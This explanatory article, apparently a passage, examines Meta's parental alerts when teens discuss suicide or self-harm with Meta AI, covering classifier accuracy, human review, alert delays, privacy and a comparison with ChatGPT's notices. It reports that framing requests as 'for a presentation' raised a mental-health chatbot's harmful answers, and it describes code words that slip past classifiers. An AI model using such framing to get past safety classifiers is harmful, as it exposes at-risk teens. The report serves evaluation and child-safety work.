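The search alerts depend instead on the number of searches. A teen researching suicide statistics for school could trigger one with a few searches, but the classifier would have no good reason to flag a conversation in which the teen asked Meta AI the same questions, because none of them concerns the teen's own safety. Meta said in February that the chat alerts would cover "certain types of conversations" about suicide or self-harm, which implies that mentioning the subject isn't enough. But Meta mentions no minimum number of messages, so one serious sentence may trigger an alert.

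Meta already uses machine learning to find worrying posts, based on signals such as "phrases and comments of concern", according to its *Suicide prevention* page. The comments are presumably replies from worried friends. A private chat with Meta AI has no such replies, so a classifier for chats has to rely on what the teen writes and perhaps the chatbot's answers. That may be one reason Meta built a new system.

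In the announcement, its suicide prevention page and its help page on topic insights, Meta doesn't name the model behind the classifier or say whether it analyses each message alone or the whole conversation. Meta also gives no threshold for a flag, list of languages or error rates. Language coverage will matter more as the alerts spread, because a classifier that works well in English may miss slang and idioms in Portuguese or Hindi. Even in the launch countries, many teens speak French or Spanish at home.

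Meta says people will review every flagged chat "as we continue to improve our detection", which suggests that it doesn't yet consider the classifier accurate enough to alert parents on its own.

### How developers build such a classifier

Developers usually start with examples that people have labelled. Qadir, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Casual From Critical*, used private Instagram conversations that people aged 13 to 21 had donated for research. Annotators had sorted the relevant passages into three groups: disclosures of the writer's own self-harm or suicidal thoughts, discussion of someone else's, and jokes or exaggeration. The researchers trained a small language model on 70% of the examples, used 10% to tune it and kept 20% unseen for the final test, because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

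A trained classifier usually scores each text by how likely it is to belong to a category. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system flags everything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more teens at risk but also flags more harmless conversations.

An audit of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, shows how much the threshold can affect reviewers' workload. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check 20,000 real conversations four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, to find cases that Ash's own classifier had missed. For September 2025, they sent clinicians every conversation that the model had flagged at least once and the classifier had not flagged. The clinicians confirmed 45 of 276, or 16%. For December, the researchers required at least three flags out of four, and the clinicians confirmed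 35 of 68, or 51%.

The researchers raised the threshold because there were more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reviewing. The two months' conversations may have differed in other ways, but the stricter threshold probably explains most of the change. Meta faces a similar limit because a person has to review every flag. If it sets the threshold low enough to catch subtle references, it will need more reviewers. Meta's policy of alerting the parent when a teen's intent is ambiguous applies only once a conversation has reached a reviewer, so it isn't evidence of how cautious the classifier is.

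Developers can also skip much of the training and give a large language model written instructions. The wording then affects how readily the model flags a conversation, much as a threshold does. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) includes one set of instructions that directs a model to be "ultra-sensitive" and to choose the suicide label whenever it is in doubt. Those instructions list recent losses and overwhelming stress among the warning signs. A classifier with instructions like these would probably flag many teens who were upset about a break-up or an exam.

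### What counts as a sign of risk

The people who label the examples need a definition of risk. Many clinicians use the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which progresses from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts of suicide, thoughts about a method, some intention to act, and a specific plan with the intention of carrying it out. It covers suicidal behaviour separately. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* applied this scale to chats from a German crisis helpline for people aged 14 to 25 and separated suicidal thoughts from "advanced suicidal engagement".

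*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts at the extremes of risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. This may matter less for the chat alerts, which also cover unclear cases, than for contacting emergency services, where Meta has to recognise an imminent risk.

Meta hasn't said where on such a scale an alert begins. A teen who wishes they had never been born is expressing a passive thought, which doesn't literally refer to hurting themselves. The choice of definition can greatly change the number of flags. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* applied a narrow and a broad definition of a mental health conversation to the same 620,699 chatbot conversations. The narrow definition covered 0.21% of the conversations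 and the broad one 4.9%, or 23 times as many. Definitions of suicide risk might not vary as much, but Meta's example leaves plenty of room for interpretation.

### Sensitivity, false positive rate and precision

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real cases that a classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real cases.

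The Ash audit provides figures for all three. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the AI systems' results. The table compares the clinicians' judgements with the auditing model's results. A conversation counts as flagged if the model flagged it at least three times out of four.

| Clinicians' judgement | Model flagged it | Model did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
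| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm present | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Neither present | 5 | 589 | 594 |
| Total | 11 | 589 | 600 |

The model flagged all 6 real cases, a sensitivity of 100%, and wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 0.8%. Because harmless conversations were so much more common, 5 of its 11 flags were still wrong, which gives a precision of 55%. The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because there were only six real cases, and the researchers' margin of error extends down to 54%.

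Precision can look much better in a test with an unrealistically high share of crises than it would be in real use. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports 98% precision and 83% sensitivity for detecting crises, but 104 of its 178 test messages were crises. Precision would almost certainly fall in ordinary conversations, where crises are rare. A balanced test can still be useful for comparing methods. *Text Psychometrics* used one this way with conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US helpline, and separately tested performance on a realistic mix.

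### Accuracy in chatbot conversations

Research on real-time detection of suicide risk in deployed consumer chatbots is "virtually nonexistent", according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. The Ash audit comes close to this kind of research, although Ash is a specialised product. Like Meta, Ash's maker runs a classifier separately from the chatbot. A fast model picks out messages that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks them to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

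Clinicians confirmed that 80 conversations this classifier had missed involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had detected another 456 of the conversations that the auditing model flagged, but the clinicians didn't review those. If all 456 were real cases, the classifier caught about 85% of the real cases that the auditing model flagged. If some weren't, it caught a smaller share.

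In 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed, Ash still gave the user crisis resources. That made up for most of the misses, because the classifier and Ash are both meant to direct the user to help, but it wouldn't make up for a missed parental alert. Meta could avoid some missed alerts by treating its chatbot's helpline replies as a reason to flag a conversation, but it hasn't said whether it does.

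Four of the audit's six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, an app for discussing mental health. The conversations came from Ash users who had agreed to share them for research. Those users probably describe their feelings more openly than a teen who mentions self-harm while asking Meta AI about homework. Detection could therefore be harder for Meta's classifier, and real cases probably make up a smaller share of Meta AI conversations than the 1% in the random sample.

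The classifier in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* had similar sensitivity (87%), a false positive rate of 5% and precision of 67%. It screened for mental health conversations of any kind, which are easier to find than signs of suicide risk because they are more common and often more explicit.

Neither study tested Meta's classifier. In 2025, months before Meta introduced the alerts, Common Sense Media called Meta AI's self-harm detection "fundamentally broken" based on the chatbot's replies.

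### Accuracy with teenagers' language

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) studied what teens typed on their own phones, including messages and web searches. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teens in groups at elevated risk of suicide. Only 749 entries, or 0.44%, concerned suicide.

The researchers compared a list of words and phrases adapted to young people's language with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Both caught 86% of the suicide-related entries, but 57% of the entries the word list flagged were actually suicide-related, compared with 36% for GPT-4o mini. Newer models would probably do better, so this is weak evidence that Meta should have used a word list.

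The study's findings about how teens write are likely to hold true for longer. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group and found that 4,399 concerned suicide. An estimated 20.2% of those were jokes or exaggeration. Another 14.5% seemed to seriously express the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Others contained passive suicidal thoughts, referred to the past or concerned someone else.

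Recognising the topic is easier than recognising a teen at risk. In Qadir and colleagues' study of Instagram messages, a model was 99% accurate at detecting whether a message concerned self-harm or suicide, but 89% accurate at telling whether it was about the writer, about someone else or a joke.

These studies have the advantage over the Ash audit of using young people's private language, and one used messages from Instagram itself. But the messages were mostly meant for other people. A teen may joke less and explain more with a chatbot, which would make detection easier. Bloom's main groups were also at higher risk than teenagers in general. In a younger group at lower risk, only 0.06% of entries concerned suicide, and the word list's combined score for sensitivity and precision fell from 0.68 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Meta's classifier has to work for teens in general, so the lower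 score may be more relevant.

Even correctly identified language is only a rough guide to a teen's condition. In the two high-risk groups, the odds of typing something the word list flagged were about a third higher for teens with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but many teens without that history also used such language.

### One message or the whole conversation

*SuiChat-CN* (2026) tested AI models on partial transcripts of Chinese group chats. The models easily recognised harmless chats from the first 30%, but often missed suicide attempts, the most serious category, until they had most of the conversation. A group chat has several writers and may take longer to reach the point than a conversation with a chatbot, but the result shows why the first few messages may not be enough.

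Context helped less in Qadir's study. When the researchers gave their model passages of 15 to 20 messages instead of single messages, its accuracy at distinguishing between personal disclosures, discussion of others and jokes rose from 89% to 91%.

If Meta's classifier analyses messages one at a time, it can act quickly but may miss a risk that emerges gradually. If it analyses whole conversations, it has to rerun as new messages arrive or wait until the teen stops writing, which would delay the alert. Meta hasn't said whether the classifier connects separate conversations that a teen has over several days.

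Meta could test this with simulated teens whose level of risk it sets in advance. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a similar method to evaluate chatbots' replies. Its ten simulated users ranged from no risk to immediate risk and differed in how openly they disclosed their risk. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each of 90 conversations. The method's main weakness is a lack of realism. Stamatis and colleagues point out that simulated users can be too agreeable.

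### Hard cases

A few short examples show what the classifier has to distinguish. Meta hasn't said how it treats any of them.

Qadir and colleagues use "This homework is killing me" as an example of exaggeration, and it should be easy to interpret. "If I fail chemistry I'm going to kill myself lol" is harder. Most teens who write it probably want sympathy about chemistry, but a teen can also use a joke to see how someone reacts to a thought they half mean. The joke looks harmless if the teen then asks for a revision timetable, but not if they write that nothing has felt worth doing for weeks.

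A teen might paste in a song verse about wanting to disappear and ask Meta AI what it means. A classifier that doesn't recognise the lyric could attribute the feeling to the teen instead of the singer. That would be reasonable if the teen added "this is exactly how I feel".

School essays can cause false alarms because they may contain many of the same words as a disclosure. A question about why Romeo and Juliet die, or a request for sources on suicide prevention, gives no sign that the teen is at risk. But a classifier that ignored everything presented as schoolwork would be easy to evade. When Stamatis and colleagues added "This is for a presentation" to prompts about self-harm and suicide, the share of harmful answers from Ash's underlying model rose from 0.4% to 10%. The test measured replies rather than flags, but similar wording could also mislead a classifier.

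A teen might write, "My friend says she doesn't want to be alive any more. What should I do?" This describes a possible emergency, though apparently not the teen's own. Meta's stated criterion for alerts concerns teens who may hurt themselves, so this message alone shouldn't lead to one. For topic insights, Meta files a question about a friend who is having a hard time under "Relationships". But some teens who ask about a friend are really asking about themselves, and one message rarely contains enough information for a classifier to distinguish the two cases.

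The hardest example may be "It won't matter after Friday". Friday could be the day of an exam, the end of a friendship or the date of a planned suicide attempt. Only the earlier messages can show which is meant, and they may not. In Mock and colleagues' tests, chatbots failed to respond properly to about half of the indirect signs. A classifier with a single task might do better, but it is most likely to miss statements like this one.

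### Code words

Shauna Pomerantz, a professor of child and youth studies at Brock University in Canada, called the alerts a step in the right direction but suspected that young people would use code words to get around them. Deschamps (2026) reported her comments on the day of the launch in *Meta to alert parents if their child discusses suicide with AI chatbot*.

Common slang is the easier part of this problem. The word list that Bloom and colleagues adapted for young people caught entries containing abbreviations and deliberate misspellings of "suicidal". Developers can add such terms once they know them, and a language model can sometimes work out an unfamiliar one from the surrounding text. Developers will still be slow to catch some new expressions, especially in languages for which they have fewer examples.

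A private code is much harder to detect. One Ash user had explained a code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm, suicidal thoughts and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's classifier didn't flag the messages because they contained nothing explicit. The chatbot interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. The classifier's failure supports Pomerantz's objection, but a teen who wants a useful answer from a chatbot generally has to explain a private code first. A classifier that analyses the whole conversation could catch some of these cases by detecting the explanation.

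None of these studies measured how often teens use codes to hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot. A teen determined to keep a parent from finding out also has easier options, such as ending supervision or using another company's chatbot. Code words may therefore cause more missed cases among teens who use them out of habit than among those trying to avoid an alert.

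## How people review flagged conversations

In the system Meta launched, a person reviews every conversation the classifier flags and decides whether to alert the parent, so software can't send a chat alert on its own. Meta said it included this step because an alert can be very distressing for a parent.

Meta has not promised to keep human review permanently, since it tied it to its continuing work on detection. If Meta later decides the classifier is accurate enough, it could send some alerts automatically, or have people check only the uncertain cases, without contradicting what it said in July.

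### The reviewers

Meta has published almost nothing about the people who review flagged conversations. It hasn't said whether they are employees or contractors, how many there are, or whether they are trained in adolescent mental health. The 75 or more clinicians who advised Meta judged the chatbot's answers, and nothing suggests that they also review flagged chats. Meta uses contractors for other sensitive work on teens and AI, including hundreds who posed as teenagers to test rival chatbots, so it may use them for these reviews too.

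Reviewers need training because some of the cases they see are hard for software to judge, such as a remark that may or may not be a joke. They also need local knowledge. Discussing ChatGPT in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, said that teens in the US talk about distress differently from teens in the Netherlands or Singapore. He said a company with users everywhere therefore needs reviewers from many places. Meta will face the same problem as it extends the alerts beyond four mostly English-speaking countries.

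Meta also hasn't said how much of a conversation the reviewer sees. It refers to reviewing "chats", which suggests more than a single message but could mean an excerpt. How much the reviewer sees could determine how they judge a message like "It won't matter after Friday", whose meaning depends on the earlier messages.

### When the teen's meaning is unclear

If the reviewer can't tell what the teen intended, Meta alerts the parent. For example, a teen might joke about failing chemistry and then hint at real despair. Meta would alert the parent unless the reviewer could rule out that the teen was suicidal.

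Meta's wording covers doubt about a teen's intent, but it doesn't clearly cover doubt about whom the teen means, as when a teen asks about a "friend" who no longer wants to be alive. A cautious reviewer might treat that as ambiguous too. Rejecting a flag on a school essay about *Romeo and Juliet* is probably the easiest part of the reviewer's job.

The rule also doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to justify an alert. One reviewer might send an alert if they think there is a one-in-twenty chance that the teen is serious, while another might want closer to even odds. Meta presumably gives its reviewers more detailed instructions, but it hasn't published them. The number of false alarms would depend heavily on those instructions and on how much of the conversation reviewers see. A reviewer who sees less of it will find more of it ambiguous and send more alerts.

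### A worked example with invented numbers

Meta has released no figures for either stage, so the numbers in this example are made up. They illustrate how the two stages interact but don't measure how well Meta's system performs.

Suppose teens have 100,000 conversations with Meta AI, of which 200 show a real risk of suicide or self-harm, and the classifier flags 90% of the real cases and 1% of the others. It would flag 180 real cases, miss 20, and wrongly flag 998 of the other 99,800 conversations. Reviewers would receive 1,178 conversations, and about 15% of them (180 ÷ 1,178) would be real cases.

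Next, suppose the reviewers approve an alert for 95% of the real cases and 20% of the others. That produces 171 correct alerts and about 200 false alarms. The table compares these numbers with those from two looser versions of the review.

| | Real cases | False alarms | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from the classifier | 180 | 998 | 1,178 | 15% |
| Alerts if reviewers pass 95% of real cases and 20% of others | 171 | 200 | 371 | 46% |
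| Alerts if reviewers pass 95% of real cases and 50% of others | 171 | 499 | 670 | 26% |
| Alerts if reviewers pass all real cases and 50% of others | 180 | 499 | 679 | 27% |

The stricter review stops about 800 false alarms and triples the share of correct alerts. But reviewers also wrongly reject nine real cases, which brings the total missed to 29. The other 20 never reached a reviewer, so better reviewer training or more reviewers couldn't catch them.

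The last two rows show the effect of alerting parents in doubtful cases. If reviewers approve alerts for half of the harmless conversations instead of a fifth, about 300 more families receive a false alarm. If the reviewers still reject the same nine real cases, they catch no additional teens. That assumption is too pessimistic, because reviewers who alert when in doubt should also approve some real cases that stricter reviewers would reject. But even if they catch all nine, there are about 33 additional false alarms for each additional teen they catch.

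Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If a false alarm leads to an awkward but kind conversation, 33 of them may be acceptable to reach one teen in danger. The trade looks much worse if some of those parents react with anger or punishment. Meta judged it worthwhile as a starting point, despite its February warning about needless notices.

That warning probably applies to some families more than others, because false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. The most lenient version produces 679 alerts from 100,000 conversations, so most parents would never receive enough to grow tired of them. But a teen who often jokes about dying could set off several false alarms, and that teen's parent might then ignore an alert about a real risk.

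The example also shows why Meta might eventually drop the review. If Meta reduced the classifier's false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and kept the sensitivity at 90%, the classifier would flag 180 real cases and about 100 others. About 64% of its flags would be correct without human review, compared with 46% after the stricter review above, and parents would be alerted sooner.

### The delay between message and alert

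Meta hasn't published a target for how soon after a teen's message the parent should be alerted, and it hasn't said what hours its reviewers work. If they work around the clock, a parent might learn before midnight about a message sent at 11 pm on Saturday. If they work only weekday office hours, the alert could arrive on Monday.

A gap like that can outlast an acute suicidal crisis. Such crises typically resolve within 24 to 48 hours, according to an experts' letter described in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"*. A parent who hears within the hour can stay with the teen and put medicines or other dangerous items out of reach, but one who hears two days later may have missed the hours when this would have helped most. Until the alert arrives, the teen has only the chatbot's reply and whatever help they seek themselves.

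A late alert can still help a teen who self-harms over weeks or months, because a parent who learns of it on Monday instead of Saturday can still arrange treatment. Delay does the most harm in the most dangerous cases.

More flags mean a longer wait. If each review took five minutes, the worked example's 1,178 flags per 100,000 conversations would take about 98 hours, or roughly twelve eight-hour shifts. The more accurate classifier would cut that to 23 hours. Meta could also shorten the wait for the most urgent cases by having reviewers review explicit statements first, but it hasn't said whether it does.

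### ChatGPT's parent notifications

OpenAI began notifying parents about ChatGPT conversations on 29 September 2025, almost ten months before Meta launched its chat alerts. A month earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT enabled his suicide. OpenAI's system resembles Meta's. A parent and teen link their accounts, software detects signs of possible self-harm, and people review the case before OpenAI notifies the parent.

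OpenAI has disclosed more about its reviewers. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described them as a small team of specially trained people. Platformer's *ChatGPT adds parental controls* reported that they were full-time employees, and Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the same in August 2026. OpenAI has not explained what their training consists of.

OpenAI's threshold for notifying parents seems to be higher than Meta's. At launch, OpenAI said it would contact parents about "signs of acute distress", and its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* now refers to "a serious self-harm concern". Meta requires only that a chat suggest a teen may be at risk, and it sends an alert when in doubt. But OpenAI also accepted at launch that it would sometimes alert parents when there was no real danger, because it thought this was better than staying silent. Neither company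 has published how many notices it sends, so this comparison is based only on their wording.

OpenAI's notices cover more subjects. In a 13 July 2026 update to its original announcement, OpenAI said it would also tell parents when it bans a linked teen's account for violent activity. It intended this to be narrow and to exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger. In August it added some situations involving eating disorders as part of a new teen version of the chatbot, described in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Trained reviewers check concerns about disordered eating, as they do for self-harm, but the process for banned accounts may differ.

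The notice briefly describes the type of concern to the parent but doesn't include the conversation. To explain why, Platformer gives the example of a queer teenager who thinks about self-harm partly because their family is unsupportive. Showing the parents the teen's exact words could make things worse. At launch, parents could ask OpenAI for some further details, such as when the conversations took place or whether the teen had explored a particular method.

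#### How quickly the notices arrive

Unlike Meta, OpenAI has stated a time target. It first did so in May for a similar feature for adults, saying in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that it tries to complete reviews in under an hour. In August, Jonas told Engadget that OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of the teen's prompt, which is stricter if the May target counts only the time a case spends with the reviewers. Jonas later told CNN that OpenAI had enough staff to meet the August target.

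Earlier tests had found much longer delays. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in October of that year that ChatGPT's alerts frequently arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation, too late in a real crisis. In a test the following month, according to Torney, the alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive. Some never came, even though the testers had explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm. Torney acknowledged in August that OpenAI might have made a lot of progress since then, but said that faster alerts would require more reviewers.

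Josh Golin of Fairplay found it hard to believe that OpenAI had hired enough people to review every troubling chat thoroughly. He wanted to know how many chats it flags and reviews each day, how many people do the work and how long they spend on each one. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky also asked how many families have linked accounts, how long notices take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one when it should. All of these questions apply to Meta too.

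#### The October 2026 test

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the alerts again after OpenAI launched the teen version. According to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts. They received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute concluded that the alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teen's words are.

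*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports two alerts in total. Several prompts can belong to one conversation, and one alert could reasonably cover them all, so this doesn't mean ChatGPT detected two emergencies out of 450. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more informative, because some testers spent up to an hour on these subjects (Fried, *Not safe for kids*, 2026).

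OpenAI disputed the result, telling Fried that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI also warns parents on its help page that notices may not start until a few hours after linking.

This explanation fits the evidence about as well as the institute's. Older accounts have had time to finish linking and have a longer history, so under either explanation, alerts would come from old accounts and not new ones. Testers could distinguish between the two by linking a new account, waiting a day and then sending an explicit message. OpenAI objected to only "much of" the testing, so its explanation may not account for every missing alert. If OpenAI is right, the notices still wouldn't protect a family that links accounts during a crisis for the first few hours.

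When an alert fails, outside testers can't tell whether the software didn't flag the conversation or a reviewer read it and decided against sending a notice. Only OpenAI can tell which happened. Fixing the first problem requires a better classifier, while fixing the second requires different instructions or training for reviewers.

OpenAI's record therefore gives little reason to assume that human review makes Meta's alerts prompt or reliable. OpenAI had employees doing the reviews and almost a year of experience when the institute ran its test, and it and the institute still disagree about whether the notices work. No outside group appears to have published a comparable test of Meta's chat alerts, although one could use the same method of linking a test account, waiting, sending scripted messages and timing any alert.

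### Strangers reading a teen's conversation

A teen may tell a chatbot something because no person is listening. If the classifier flags the conversation, a stranger reads at least part of it and may learn much more than what caused the flag, such as the teen's sexuality, a parent's drinking or a friend's secret.

Most of those teens may not be at risk. In the worked example, reviewers read 1,178 conversations to send 371 alerts under the stricter review. The other 807 conversations lead to no alert, and the teens may never find out that someone read them. Using the classifier with fewer false positives would cut the number of conversations reviewers read by about three quarters, so better detection would protect teens' privacy as well as spare parents needless worry.

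The review also protects teens' privacy in one respect. Without it, the parents of all 998 wrongly flagged teens in the example would receive an alert. Many teens would probably rather have a reviewer they don't know read a bleak joke than have their parents told that they might be suicidal. Larry Magid's endorsement of the alerts mentioned "careful review", but how careful it is depends on the reviewers, and Meta has disclosed little about them.

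Under its 2025 general terms for AI products, Meta may review what users write to its AIs, either automatically or manually. Few 14-year-olds are likely to have read those terms or to remember them while upset. A teen who agreed to supervision and relied on Meta's guide to it wouldn't have learned that a person might read their chats, because the guide still omitted the chat alerts in late October.

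It is also unclear whether reviewers read the conversations of teens who have no supervising parent. Meta said that people would review all flagged chats before it sends an alert, but it has nobody to alert about these teens. Reading their chats could still help Meta find mistakes in its classifier, but would reduce the teens' privacy. OpenAI has been similarly unclear. It told Engadget that it alerts only parents with linked accounts, but didn't clarify what it does, if anything, when it flags an unlinked account over eating disorders.

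According to *OpenAI balances teen safety privacy and age prediction in AI*, OpenAI's general principle is to limit even its own employees' access to conversations, but to put teens' safety ahead of privacy when the two conflict. Before a reviewer looks at a case, ChatGPT tells adults who use Trusted Contact that it may notify the person they chose, and encourages them to contact that person themselves. OpenAI describes no such warning for teens.

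Such a warning would let a teen speak to a parent first or explain that the message was a song lyric. It could also prompt a teen in danger to stop writing or to end supervision before the alert goes out. Other safeguards carry less risk, such as hiding the teen's name until the reviewer has decided and deleting the reviewer's copy of the conversation soon after a flag is rejected. Meta may already do both, but its announcement doesn't cover whether reviewers can see names or how long Meta keeps the conversations they read.

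## What the parent receives

Once a reviewer approves an alert, Meta notifies the supervising parent that their teen may be at risk and offers expert advice on how to talk about it. The Next Web, citing CNET, reported that the parent doesn't see the teen's exact message. ConnectSafely, whose chief executive had pushed for the alerts, wrote that parents don't get the full conversation.

### The notification and its wording

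Meta did not say in its launch announcement how chat alerts are delivered, so it is unclear whether they arrive by text, by email or only inside Instagram. ABC News gave the feature's name as "Parent Alerts". Social Media Today described Meta's images of the alert, which showed links to support resources, but didn't give the alert's wording. It also reported that Meta was still refining its messages to avoid distressing parents, so the wording may have changed since July.

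The alert almost certainly mentions suicide or self-harm, because the advice that comes with it would make little sense otherwise, but it may not distinguish between them. A parent would want to know which it was, since a teen who is planning suicide needs help immediately, and needs different help from a teen who cuts to cope with stress.

Meta hasn't said whether the alert summarises the conversation or indicates how worried the reviewer was. Because Meta sends alerts in ambiguous cases too, the parent of a teen who made a bleak joke may get the same alert as the parent of a teen who described a plan. Neither parent can safely assume the alert is a false alarm before talking to their teen.

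Parents may also not know when the conversation took place. A phone shows when the notification arrived, but that could be well after the teen wrote to Meta AI, depending on how long the review took. When OpenAI launched its own notices, parents could ask when the conversations had taken place, but Meta has not described a similar option.

The alert leaves out the teen's words, which protects the teen's privacy but gives the parent very little information for judging how urgent the situation is. Usually only the teen can tell the parent more.

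### How search alerts arrive

Meta gave much more detail about how it delivers its search alerts. It sends them by email, text or WhatsApp, depending on which contact details it has for the parent, who also gets a notification in the app. Tapping the notification opens a full-screen message about the teen's repeated attempts to search for suicide or self-harm terms. The parent can then open expert resources on how to discuss it.

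This message covers suicide and self-harm together. Meta doesn't say that the message includes the teen's search terms, so a parent may not be able to tell whether the teen looked up the word "suicide" or typed a phrase about wanting to hurt themselves.

Meta says the chat alerts build on the search alerts. They may well use the same channels and screen, but Meta hasn't confirmed this. The channel matters because a parent who set up supervision a year ago and rarely opens Instagram could easily miss a notice that appears only there. Parents can reduce that risk by checking that Meta has their current phone number and email address, and that their phone allows notifications from the app.

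### Whether the teen knows about the alert

According to Social Media Today, Meta also planned to notify teens about the July update, as it had with the search alerts. These notices tell teens that the feature exists, but Meta hasn't said whether it also tells a teen when it sends their parent either kind of alert.

If Meta doesn't tell teens that it has alerted a parent, many will find out only when the parent raises the subject, and some never will. If Meta does tell them, a frightened teen might learn of the alert while alone, hours before the parent gets home. A parent therefore can't be sure whether the teen is expecting the conversation.

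### The separate list of topics

Supervising parents can also see topic insights, a list of the subjects their teen has discussed with Meta AI. Meta sends an alert when it believes something may be wrong, but parents have to check the list themselves, under "Their AI interactions" on the teen's dashboard in Family Center.

Meta compiles the seven-day list separately for each app, so a parent looking at Instagram wouldn't see topics from Messenger. The list includes subjects that the chatbot refused to discuss. Meta's help page names 16 possible topics, from Academics to Writing, but doesn't explain which ten Meta shows if a teen has raised more than ten. The parent sees neither the teen's messages nor the chatbot's replies.

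Parents can tap a topic to see narrower categories. Meta displays every category within the topic even if the teen raised only one, so parents cannot tell from the list which one it was.

For the same reason, a parent can't use the list to check an alert. A teen who tells Meta AI about suicidal thoughts would probably produce a "Health and Well-being" entry, but so would many harmless questions. The absence of that entry wouldn't be reassuring either, because Meta may be unable to categorise messages that are very short or lack context, and it then shows "No topics available yet". A despairing message of three or four words might not produce an entry, and any entry would disappear after a week.

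### What parents are advised to do

Meta describes the advice in the chat alert only as expert resources for approaching these conversations. Its announcement does not name the experts or reproduce the text, so it is unclear whether the advice tells parents to ask directly about suicide or to lock up medicines. Meta's public suicide prevention page links to helplines and to tips for people worried about a friend or relative, but the page itself has no instructions for a parent who has just received an alert.

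Meta has published much fuller advice to go with the topic list. It worked with the Cyberbullying Research Center on 11 questions parents can ask teens about AI, each with a tip. The questions are meant for ordinary conversations about using AI, but a worried parent who opens the topic list after an alert could easily see them first.

The US 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline's BeThe1To campaign promotes five steps for helping someone who may be suicidal. The table compares this advice with Meta's tips.

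| Step | 988 Lifeline's advice | Meta's tips for talking about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Ask directly whether the person is thinking about suicide | Asking about friends or classmates is usually easier than asking about the teen's own choices |
| Be there | Listen without judging | Listen, and try not to react with alarm |
| Help keep them safe | Ask about any plan or attempt, and put distance between the person and anything they might use | None |
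| Help them connect | Help them reach a crisis line, a therapist or other support | Encourage the teen to take important matters to someone they know and trust |
| Follow up | Contact them again in the following days | None on checking a teen's safety |

Both sets of advice recommend listening calmly, but they differ on how to begin. Asking indirectly about classmates is a sensible way to start talking about homework and AI, but after an alert it could let the teen avoid the subject. Research has found that asking about suicide doesn't increase suicidal thoughts, though many parents fear that using the word will put the idea in a child's head.

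The advice on evasive answers is an even worse fit. If a teen is vague about whether AI has ever made them uncomfortable, Meta's tip is "don't press. Just leave it be." A parent who followed that tip after an alert might stop just before the teen disclosed something serious. The tips have a different purpose, so this isn't a flaw in them, but they can't replace the resources in the alert.

Making the home safer is the step parents are most likely to overlook, because it doesn't involve talking. It usually means locking up medicines, including ordinary painkillers, and storing any firearms outside the home or locked away and unloaded. A parent can do this on the first evening, before they know how serious the risk is.

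Parents can also call a crisis line themselves for advice. The number is 988 in the United States and Canada, 116 123 (Samaritans) in the United Kingdom, and 13 11 14 (Lifeline) in Australia. If a teen is in immediate danger, the parent should stay with them and call the emergency services.

### An invented family's first conversation

In this invented example, Karen and her 15-year-old daughter, Molly, live in Ohio. The example assumes that a chat alert arrives the same way as a search alert.

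On Sunday night Molly tells Meta AI that everyone would be better off without her. The chatbot gives her the 988 number and suggests talking to a parent, but she closes the app. The classifier flags the conversation. A reviewer can't tell how serious she was and approves an alert.

Karen gets a text at 7:40 on Monday morning, after Molly has left for school. She opens a screen that mentions suicide or self-harm and offers a link to advice. She doesn't know what Molly wrote or that Molly wrote it the night before. The topic list shows "School", "Entertainment" and "Health and Well-being", which doesn't help her find out.

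Karen first needs to know whether Molly is safe, so she calls the school and asks the counsellor to stay with Molly until she gets there. Another adult learns about the alert before Molly has had a chance to explain, but Karen can't rule out an emergency. If nobody could find Molly, Karen would call 911.

In the car, Karen tells Molly that Instagram alerted her to something Molly had told Meta AI. She says she hasn't seen the conversation. Molly might otherwise assume that her mother has read all of it. Then Karen asks Molly whether she is thinking about killing herself.

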